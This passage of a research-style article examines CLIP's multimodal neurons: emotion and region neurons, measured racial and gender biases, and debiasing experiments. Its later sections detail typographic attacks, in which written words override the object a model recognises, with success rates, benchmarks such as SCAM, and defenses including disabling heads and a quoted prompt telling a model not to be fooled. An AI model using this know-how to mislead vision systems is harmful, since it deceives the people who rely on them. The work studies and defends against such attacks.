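where $z_{i,n}$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$, $a_i^h$ is the head's attention to that position, and $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ is a fixed row of weights. The bracket is a single number, so each pair always pushes the image vector along the same line. Replacing each pair's contribution with one fixed direction left ImageNet accuracy unchanged, as the algebra would lead one to expect.

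A whole neuron combines its rows for the various heads in proportions that change from image to image, but the bilinear formula assumes fixed proportions. This explains the drop from 70.7% to 66.9% with one direction per neuron. Even that test was lenient, because Bu and Gandelsman still measured how far the neuron pushed along its direction for each image, an amount the bilinear formula also has to predict. The approximation therefore seems good enough to show which neurons matter for a class, but individual weights can mislead. In RN50x16, neuron 624 responds to butterflies, while its pairing with head 21 responds mainly to butterflies on clothing, and a single weight for the neuron cannot capture that difference. Some neuron-head pairs also respond to unrelated things.

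### Emotion sums

Goh and colleagues used the formula to study how CLIP handles the many emotions that have no neuron of their own. They took a psychologist's list of feeling words and put each word into three sentences, such as "i am feeling bored" and "a photo of me with a bored expression on my face". They computed $W x_{\text{text}}$ for every sentence and labeled each result with its emotion. They then used sparse logistic regression, a classifier restricted to a few inputs, to find the neurons that best distinguish one emotion's weights from the others'. They manually removed the neurons that respond to bigrams (letter or word pairs).

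The results read like sums:

| Emotion | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Bored | relaxed + grumpy |
| Jealous | success + grumpy |
| Surprised | celebration + shock |
| Interested | question mark + heart |
| Inquisitive | question mark + shocked |
| Intimate | soft smile + heart − sick |

Neurons for objects and periods also help represent emotions. "Powerful" uses a lightning neuron, and "embarrassed" uses one for the years 2000 to 2012. The mental illness neuron helps represent "stressed", "anxious" and "mad".

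Because the formula is approximate, the researchers checked the sums in the network. They fed it a blank image, raised the activation of the top neuron in each sum and confirmed that the score of the emotion word went up. This supports the sign of the largest weight, but it does not test the other neurons in the sum or show that the relaxed and grumpy neurons together favor "bored" over "tired". Cleaning the sums by hand also makes them look tidier than the regression's output.

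The team then looked for broader structure by factorizing all the weight lists, or approximating each one as a mixture of a few shared patterns. With two patterns, the result roughly matched the axes psychologists call valence (pleasant or unpleasant) and arousal (calm or excited). With seven, it nearly matched a standard division into happy, surprised, sad, bad, disgusted, fearful and angry, except that "disgusted" was replaced by a group around affection, with words such as "loving" and "lonely".

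Much of this structure may come from the language side. Each weight list is a text vector multiplied by the same table, so if the text network places "sad" near "lonely", their weights on image neurons will tend to be similar too. The word list also came from work on feeling wheels, diagrams that already sort emotions into such groups. Factorizing the text vectors directly would show how much $W$ and the image neurons add, but Goh and colleagues do not report that comparison. The calculation used no photographs, so the sums describe how CLIP represents a sentence about a feeling, and only indirectly what it detects in a face. Goh and colleagues did not test whether photos of people who look bored activate the relaxed and grumpy neurons together.

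### Region neurons

A region neuron responds to a part of the world, firing for the names of its countries and cities, local architecture, clothing and wildlife, well-known people, and faces of its most common ethnicity. Many also respond to the right part of an unlabeled world map. The regions range in size from the Northern Hemisphere, whose neuron responds to moose and coniferous forest, to the US West Coast. Every CLIP model examined has an Australia neuron, but some have no neuron for the United Kingdom and seem to group it with Europe.

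To count region neurons, the researchers rendered English words as images and listed the five that activated each neuron most. For 64 neurons in RN50x4, or 2.5%, all five words were explicitly geographic. This count misses a Canada neuron that responds to "hockey", so the team also estimated what share of the neurons with fewer geographic words were region neurons. That gave about 4% under a conservative definition and up to 8% under a liberal one. The range is wide because some neurons have a second, weaker link to a place, such as an entrepreneurship neuron that fires for California.

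RN50x4 has three neurons for different parts of Africa. Together they make up about 4% of its region neurons, although Africa has about 15% of the world's people. Cammarata labeled more than 400 images for one of them without seeing the activations. The strongest activations came from flags, country names, maps and the logos of local phone companies. Medium activations, which are far more common, mostly reflected the ethnicity of the people in the picture. The team thinks this is because nearly every photo of a person gives weak evidence about a region, while a flag is rare but gives strong evidence.

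The article calls this the East Africa neuron, but the caption of its plot lists "Ghana", a West African country, as the word that activates it most. One of the two is probably a labeling mistake. The article acknowledges that its authors lacked the cultural knowledge to tell the three neurons apart in detail.

Someone checking this neuron for bias on OpenAI Microscope could easily miss its response to ethnicity, because the top images are mostly flags and names.

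### Prejudice inside the model

Some links between places and subjects are harmful. OpenAI listed three by number: neuron 1895, a Middle East neuron associated with terrorism; neuron 395, an immigration neuron that responds to Latin America; and neuron 1257, which fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. The emotion sums contain similar links. "Pressured" includes a neuron for Asian culture, "confident" includes one for overweight people, and "accepted" includes one for LGBT symbols.

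Goh and colleagues also describe a terrorism/Islam neuron, probably number 1895, that responds to images of the words "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror" as well as "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". To check that the link did not depend on one neuron, they used the image-based word embeddings from the previous section. With $v(a)$ for the activations of the drawn word $a$ and $m$ for the average over 10,000 English words, the similarity of two words is

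$$\cos\big(v(a) - m,\; v(b) - m\big)$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Subtracting the average removes what all these pictures have in common, such as black letters on a white background. Without the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" score about 0.98, mostly because of these shared features. With it, "Terrorist" and "Muslims" score 0.52, which similar spelling can hardly explain. This is the highest value the team saw for "Terrorist" with any word that doesn't contain "terror".

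This is strong evidence of an association between two written words. For that association to produce biased behavior, a photo of a Middle Eastern man would have to activate the neuron, as the drawn word "Muslim" does, and the caption "a photo of a terrorist" would have to give the neuron a positive weight. The extra score would then have to be large enough, after the contributions of the 2,559 other neurons, for that caption to outscore the competing ones. Any of these conditions can fail. For example, neuron 1257's activation doesn't distinguish a dark-skinned person from a gorilla, but the activations of other neurons might.

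Goh and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron for a sensitive topic does not necessarily make a network prejudiced. They suggest that a neuron that detects hate speech could even help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it. But they treat such neurons as warning signs of possible biases that nobody thought to test for, such as treating parents differently when a child's drawing hangs in the background. OpenAI expected the associations to remain in the system and affect its use, with or without further training.

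The direct test would be to set neuron 1895 to zero in RN50x4, which the public weights allow, and see whether captions about terrorism then score lower on photos of Middle Eastern people. Later researchers mostly measured the outputs of CLIP's vision transformers, so their results can show that a bias exists, but not whether OpenAI's numbered neurons cause it.

### Measurements of CLIP's outputs

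*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, August 2021), OpenAI's own audit, tested how the ViT-L/14 model classified 10,000 face photos from FairFace, a dataset with labels for race, gender and age. The model could choose from 14 combinations of race and gender, four non-human labels including "gorilla", and three crime-related labels ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). It gave 4.9% of all the photos a non-human label. The rate was 14.4% for photos of Black people and below 8% for every other group. Neuron 1257 gave reason to fear this kind of error, though it is in a different network.

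CLIP gave crime-related labels to 24.9% of white people, 24.4% of Indian people, 19.7% of Middle Eastern people and 16.4% of Black people. Men received them more often than women, at 16.5% against 9.8%. The label list did not include "terrorist", so these figures don't contradict the association in neuron 1895, but they show that a general link between ethnicity and crime in CLIP would have been a poor guess.

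Results also depended on which labels were available. The share of people aged 10 to 19 who received a crime-related or non-human label fell from 29.5% to 14.7% when Agarwal and colleagues added the label "child". In another test, on photos of members of the US Congress, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women and "mobster" and "prisoner" for men, but only when the researchers counted labels with a probability as low as 0.5%. At a threshold of 4%, the leading labels for both were words like "lawmaker", so an association can be present in the scores without deciding the top label.

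Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether the terrorism association extends from written words to photographs of people. They wrote captions for 374 potentially harmful words and retrieved the 100 FairFace photos that CLIP matched best to each. For "terrorist", these were mostly Middle Eastern men. In OpenCLIP, a version trained on public data, Middle Eastern faces scored about one standard deviation higher for the word than other faces.

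Cropping photos to the face removes flags and weapons, but other features that could affect the score remain. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen and Knott, 2024) varied one property at a time in synthetic faces. Age, gender and race all changed CLIP's social judgments, with the most extreme values for Black women. Facial expression mattered more than age, and lighting mattered as much as age. If one group smiles less often in a dataset, part of its apparent disadvantage may come from that difference in expression.

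### Where the associations come from

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* attributes CLIP's biases to its training data, image-text pairs that the paper describes as "unfiltered and uncurated". OpenAI's later post describes the same data as a curated subset of the internet. OpenAI never released the data, so researchers study LAION-400M, a public collection of similar size, instead.

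Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and ethnicity of about 200 million people in the dataset's images. They selected images whose captions contain any of 63 crime-related words. The share of Middle Eastern people in these images was about three times as large as in the whole dataset (206% higher). The share of Black people was 51% higher, and that of white people was 22% lower. The ethnicity labels are rough, since even two human annotators agreed only moderately, but labeling noise alone is unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

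For gender, the team also compared bias in the data with bias in the model. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated how often the word appears with images of women rather than men, and how strongly a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M associates it with either. A linear fit explained 57% to 71% of the variation between categories, depending on which photos they used to test the model. Simple co-occurrence therefore accounts for much of CLIP's gender bias. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired these words with people who aren't white.

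### Attempts to edit the bias out

If particular components carry a bias, removing them might remove it. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, looked for attention heads in a ViT-L/14 model whose output matches words for gender. They replaced the output of four of the 384 heads with each head's average over all images, so that it no longer varied with the picture. On photos of 42 professions, the link between gender and predicted profession fell from 0.381 to 0.362, on a scale where 0 means no link. Accuracy rose slightly, from 64.3% to 64.7%. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers had no such effect.

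The overall change is small, but the change for doctors is large. The original model misclassified 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. The edit lowered the figure for women to 55.3%, and a single head accounted for most of the improvement. Accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 percentage points, so part of the bias moved elsewhere. The method hardly reduced age bias. Yasser and colleagues chose their cutoffs for selecting heads by trying 2,400 combinations on the same images they used for evaluation. The random heads used for comparison were not tuned this way, so the comparison somewhat favors their method.

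Removing heads can lower accuracy far more. In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) switched off the heads that most consistently represent one concept. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16 model, this reduced racial skew in image searches for occupations from 64.6 to 55.6, but accuracy on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, fell from 68.2% to 51.7%. They describe the reduction in skew as consistent across models, but in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 racial skew rose slightly, from 59.3 to 59.8. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) tries to limit the loss of accuracy by averaging out the heads that carry a misleading association and then strengthening the signal for the correct class in other heads.

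Reducing one bias can increase another. Hamidieh and colleagues tested a CLIP model that other researchers had adjusted to reduce gender bias. It showed less gender bias but the most racial bias of the four models compared, and it linked "terrorist" to Middle Eastern men even more strongly than OpenAI's original model did.

*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses finer units, the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's output for face photos. The researchers found features that are active for one group and not for others, set them to zero, and blended the autoencoder's reconstruction with the original vector. At a blend of 60%, gender skew in image retrieval fell from 18.8 to 14.2, while accuracy on an easy ten-class test fell from 99.5% to 97.5%. With the reconstruction alone, skew fell to 10.6, but accuracy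 dropped to 59.1%.

The control experiment undercuts the explanation for gender. At full strength, switching off random features gave a gender skew of 10.6, and switching off the gender features gave 10.5. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from passing the vector through the autoencoder, which seems to lose information about gender and much else. The age and race features did have separate effects. Switching off the age features reduced age skew to 72.7, compared with 90.1 for random features, and switching off the race features reduced racial skew to 43.5, compared with 57.6.

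## Typographic attacks, in which written words override the picture

A typographic attack adds written words to a scene or image so that a model names the words instead of the object. In *Reading Isn't Believing*, Noever and Miller Noever (2021) put the word "bee" over a picture of a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP called it a bee with more than 98% confidence.

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read. After research for *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* found that CLIP was using text to classify images, Radford proposed typographic attacks and Chelsea Voss tested them.

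Researchers already knew other ways to fool image classifiers. One is to perturb many pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Another is an adversarial patch, a sticker with a computed pattern that makes a network classify an image as, say, a toaster. One group 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier mistook for a rifle from every angle. All of these attacks take computation, whereas a typographic attack can be made with a pen and is visible to anyone. Goh and colleagues call it weaker than the older attacks because it works only on models with multimodal neurons, but stronger because a six-year-old could carry it out without access to the model.

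### How a word could outvote the picture

The proposed explanation is based on how neuron activations are added up to choose a class. OpenAI's example is neuron 1330, a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two neurons matter. A dog neuron counts toward "dog" and the finance neuron counts toward "piggy bank", each with a weight of one.

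| Picture | Dog neuron | Finance neuron | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5 | 1 | dog |
| Dog with "$$$" written over it | 4 | 8 | piggy bank |

The dog neuron fires slightly less because the writing hides part of the dog, but it still fires strongly. The network has detected the dog, but the finance neuron's contribution outweighs the dog neuron's. The sum doesn't show whether the finance neuron fired for an object or for a string of characters. Converting the scores to probabilities in the usual way gives the winning class about 98% in both rows, so the model's confidence doesn't reveal the error either. The bilinear score for captions is also a weighted sum, so the same error can happen in zero-shot classification.

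### The 2021 test

To measure how often this works, the team pasted text onto 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, using the same font and the same eight positions. A linear probe on RN50x4 then classified the images. It had classified 74.2% of them correctly before the attack, so it must have used far more neurons than the probe with about three per class. An attack counted as a success if the probe ranked the target class first with the text but not without it.

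| Text | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The article also gives a best success rate of 97%, with around 7% of pixels changed, but does not specify the attack, and none of these four reached that rate. The figure could belong to one of the other words the team lists as effective ("rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod" and "library"), or be a misstatement of the 95.4% for "trash".

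The team found "shark" and those five words by searching ImageNet's class names for short ones that worked. They found the other three, "trash", "meow" and "$$$", by looking for neurons that seemed sensitive to text. These three are more informative. "Trash" does not appear in "waste container", nor "meow" in "Siamese cat", so the network must link the word to the subject rather than match letters to a class name. But "$$$", the example OpenAI used to explain the mechanism, was less successful than "shark", "trash" or "meow".

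The rates are weak evidence of how often an arbitrary word would work on an arbitrary picture, since the team selected words that worked and wrote each one eight times. ImageNet's classes may also have helped the attacker, because they divide dogs into many breeds and the written word only had to outscore the top breed rather than all of them combined. For one clean photo of a Chihuahua, the model gave "Chihuahua" 17.5% and spread much of the rest over other dog breeds. With "pizza" written on the photo, "pizza" got 83.7%.

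Noever and Miller Noever tested the limits of the effect on single pictures rather than a measured sample. The label "beetle" made CLIP classify the apple as a bee, even though "beetle" was not among the available classes. A small "bike" label on a Model T lowered CLIP's certainty without changing its answer, while larger labels such as "oxcart" did change it. On a crossword puzzle full of other words, "meat loaf" had to be much larger than the surrounding words to determine CLIP's answer. They also drew the word "alphabet" in letters made of spider webs, but CLIP classified the image as a spider web.

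### The Stroop comparison

Goh and colleagues compare the attacks with the Stroop effect. People asked to name the ink color of the word "green" printed in red answer more slowly and make more mistakes than when the word and ink color match. When the team gave CLIP pictures of this kind and had it choose the ink color by zero-shot classification, its error rate was very high.

CLIP's behavior resembles the Stroop effect only loosely. The classic measure of the effect is reaction time, which has no counterpart in CLIP because it performs the same amount of computation on every picture. People slow down but usually get the color right. They have also been told to name the ink color, whereas CLIP only receives candidate captions. On the internet, a picture of the word "green" probably has a caption containing "green", whatever the color of the letters, so CLIP's answer may be wrong in the Stroop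 test but a good match by the standard it was trained on.

### Do multimodal neurons cause the weakness?

The 2021 article does not establish that the finance neuron causes the piggy bank error. The team used neurons to choose attack words, but the article reports no experiment in which they switched a neuron off and repeated the attack. OpenAI describes the error as the result of forcing the finance neuron to fire, but the team did this by writing dollar signs on the picture, which can change the activity of other neurons too. Setting the finance neuron, number 1330, to zero and rerunning the "$$$" attack would help test the explanation. If the success rate stayed close to 36.4%, other neurons would have to be carrying the signal.

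Later researchers did switch components off, though in CLIP's vision transformers. These models split a picture into patches and add a summary vector, which collects information from the patches through attention heads and finally becomes the image vector. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained two linear probes on the summary vector at every layer, one to name the object and one to name a word written over it. Accuracy on the object rose gradually through the network, while accuracy on the word stayed low through the early layers, rose steeply in the second half and ended above 99%.

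To find the heads responsible, they added text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went there. With $A_{h,t}(x)$ for the attention that head $h$ pays to patch $t$ of picture $x$ when it updates the summary vector, the score is

$$T_h = \sum_x \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t} A_{h,t}(x)}$$

They then went down the ranking, disabling one head at a time and keeping it disabled only if accuracy on attacked images rose. A disabled head no longer writes to the summary vector. The search stopped when accuracy on clean images had dropped by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row had brought no gain. It selected 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and at most about 10% in any model.

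The largest accuracy gain on attacked ImageNet pictures was 22.06 points, from 46.70% to 68.76%, while the same model lost 0.66 points on clean ones. Losses on other clean datasets were occasionally larger, up to 1.74 points for one model on aircraft types. The researchers also varied the heads' attention gradually instead of removing it, and found that the attack weakened as a head attended more to the summary vector itself and less to the patches.

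This is good causal evidence that written words affect the image vector largely through a few attention heads, and that a model can recognize objects nearly as well without those heads. It does not identify the features that the words activate, so it does not establish what role multimodal neurons play. The result also does not apply directly to RN50x4, whose only attention heads are in the pooling layer. The Spider-Man neuron comes before that layer and responds to the word "spider", so much of RN50x4's text recognition must happen in its convolutions.

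In July 2026, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, described a faster way to find the heads. Attention alone can mislead, because a head may look at text without passing on what it says. They therefore draw random directions $u$ in a head's output and score each patch $j$ by

$$A_j \big(V_j(u) - F(u)\big)$$

where $A_j$ is the attention to the patch, $V_j(u)$ the amount of the direction it carries, and $F(u)$ the amount in the head's output as a whole. A patch scores high if the head attends to it and it carries more of the direction than the mixture does. Heads whose high scores fall mostly on text stand out from others in their layer. The search needs 1,280 unlabeled images and takes less than a minute per model.

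Suppressing these heads raised the accuracy of ViT-H/14, a large model, from 53.4% to 76.2% on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs with handwritten labels. The share of pictures for which the model named the written word fell from 42.0% to 14.4%. Averaged over five models and four datasets, the method beat Dyslexify by about 6 points, but Dyslexify had only a small part of the data it normally uses. Against Dyslexify's published figures, the method's average lead is between 4 and 5 points on the three datasets both were tested on, and Dyslexify is ahead on two of the three for ViT-L/14.

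### Photographs with handwritten notes

The broadest measurement of these attacks is *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025). Nine people photographed 1,162 everyday scenes, each showing an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated word written on it. The collection covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words. The researchers also made a clean version by painting over the writing in the color of the note. Each model had to choose between two answers, the object and the written word.

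| Model | Writing painted over | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 (OpenAI) | 97.76% | 36.61% |
| CLIP RN50x4 (OpenAI) | 98.19% | 32.90% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.50% | 58.43% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 98.97% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% |
| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% |

RN50x4 labeled about two thirds of the SCAM photographs with the written word instead of the object. This rate is not comparable with the 95.4% for "trash" or the 36.4% for "$$$". An attack in the 2021 test succeeded only if the model ranked the target class above 999 others. SCAM gives the model only two options, the object and the written word, so every mistake counts as a successful attack. The earlier test also used eight printed copies of hand-picked words and a probe fitted to labeled images, while SCAM uses one handwritten note and, for CLIP models, zero-shot captions.

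Across the 99 models of CLIP's general type, accuracy fell by 26 points on average. Model size made no noticeable difference, but training data did. Versions of one architecture, ViT-B/16, scored from 39.71% with OpenAI's data to 91.82% with a public collection filtered by its captions. The unfiltered collection gave 88.72%. Keeping only the pictures that OpenAI's CLIP matched best to their captions lowered accuracy to 71.15%, probably because CLIP gives high scores to pictures in which the caption's words are visible, so filtering with it selects pictures that train a model to read.

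Some models were immune, apparently because they had not learned to recognize written words. One ViT-B/32 trained on a medium-sized dataset scored 89.15% on the clean photographs and 90.78% on the attacked ones. Consistent with this explanation, among models trained on the same data, the one with the largest patches, which presumably blur small writing most, was the least vulnerable. Architecture also mattered, with OpenAI's transformers averaging 43.63% and its ResNets 35.76%.

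LLaVA joins a CLIP image network to a language model. All the LLaVA models in SCAM use the same OpenAI image network, which scores 33.85% by itself. The version with the largest language model did far better than the smaller ones, so a language model can evidently make up for much of the image network's weakness. Size doesn't fully explain the results, since the version with 13 billion parameters did no better than the one with 7 billion, and a Llama model with 90 billion scored only 71.01%.

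A more robust image encoder does not automatically make the full model more robust. Westerhoff and colleagues retrained a small LLaVA with an encoder that scores 74.76% on its own, but the retrained model scored 45.48% on attacked images, compared with 54.69% for the original. It also did worse on clean photographs. They tried only one replacement, with no tuning, so the result does not show that the encoder is unimportant.

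### Newer models

SCAM has become easy for some commercial models. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) reports a score of 99.1% for GPT-4.1-mini on the handwritten notes. The model scored only 54.8% on a harder test, in which a vision-language model wrote misleading text to suit each picture. Three open models scored between 4.5% and 17.1% on that test. A model with a high SCAM score can therefore ignore an unrelated word on a note, but may still be misled by text designed to mislead it.

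The attention heads that carry written words seem to matter less in newer vision-language models. When Liu and colleagues disabled them in the models' image networks, accuracy on questions about attacked pictures rose by 1 to 1.7 points for Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 and by less than a quarter of a point for InternVL3.5. Hufe and colleagues had anticipated this kind of problem because such systems pass all the image patches to the language model, not just the summary vector.

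Both of these 2026 papers tested models released by 2025. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash et al., 2026) tested models from 2026, including GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, but on a different problem. Each of its 300 images contains two overlapping texts, one in sharp outlines and one in soft shading. People read the shaded text in 96.3% of the images. No model exceeded 1%, even when told to look for it, although most read the outlined text nearly perfectly. When the researchers shrank the images until the outlines vanished, the models read the shaded text at least 93.7% of the time. Sharp lettering can thus hide other text from current models, but the experiment didn't test whether a word would still override an object.

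### The cost of a model that cannot read

People often want an image model to read text, for instance on street signs, packaging or charts. Hufe and colleagues measured how much their defense reduces this ability by having the altered models identify words in pictures. Accuracy fell by 8 to 30 percentage points. For ViT-L, it dropped from about 66% to 35.5% on the easier version of the test. They recommend such models only where being misled by text is more dangerous than failing to read it. Their example is a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions. On one set of melanoma images, added labels cut its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and disabling the heads brought it back to 81.4%.

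On attacked ImageNet pictures, a cruder defense beat Dyslexify for all five model sizes, in one case by 79.56% to 68.76%. It uses software to find text and blur it before the image reaches the model, and it hardly affected results on clean pictures. But the software has to run on every image, and it removes useful text as well as misleading text.

Lu and colleagues propose a defense that tries to keep useful text. They first found that attacks depend more on what the text means than on how it looks. Lightly blurring the text, rotating it or changing its font raised average accuracy from 57.08% to only 64.64%, while removing or replacing its meaning raised it to 86.57%, close to the 88.92% for clean images. Their defense finds text that might affect the answer and makes two copies of the picture, each with a different irrelevant word in its place. If the model gives the same answer for both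 copies, the defense uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the model's answer for the original picture. It should usually keep the original answer to a question about a street sign, because the model will tend to answer differently for the two copies.

The defense corrected 68% to 75% of the errors that attacks had caused and made wrong about 1% or less of the answers that were right despite the attack. For Qwen2.5-VL, the model analyzed most closely, it preserved about 80% of the score on ordinary text-reading questions, compared with 40% when using a single edited copy. The other 20% or so was lost when both copies led to the same wrong answer. The method also requires several extra runs of the model for each picture.

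Telling a model to ignore the text would be easier, but the evidence that it works is mixed. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) reports that adding a few words to the prompt reduced LLaVA 1.5's loss of accuracy. Westerhoff and colleagues added "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to their prompt and saw almost no change. In LLaVA, such an instruction reaches only the language model, after the image network has processed the picture. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) gives the instruction to the image network itself. An instruction to name the object while ignoring text made the network considerably more accurate on attacked pictures, and it could still read the words when given a different instruction.
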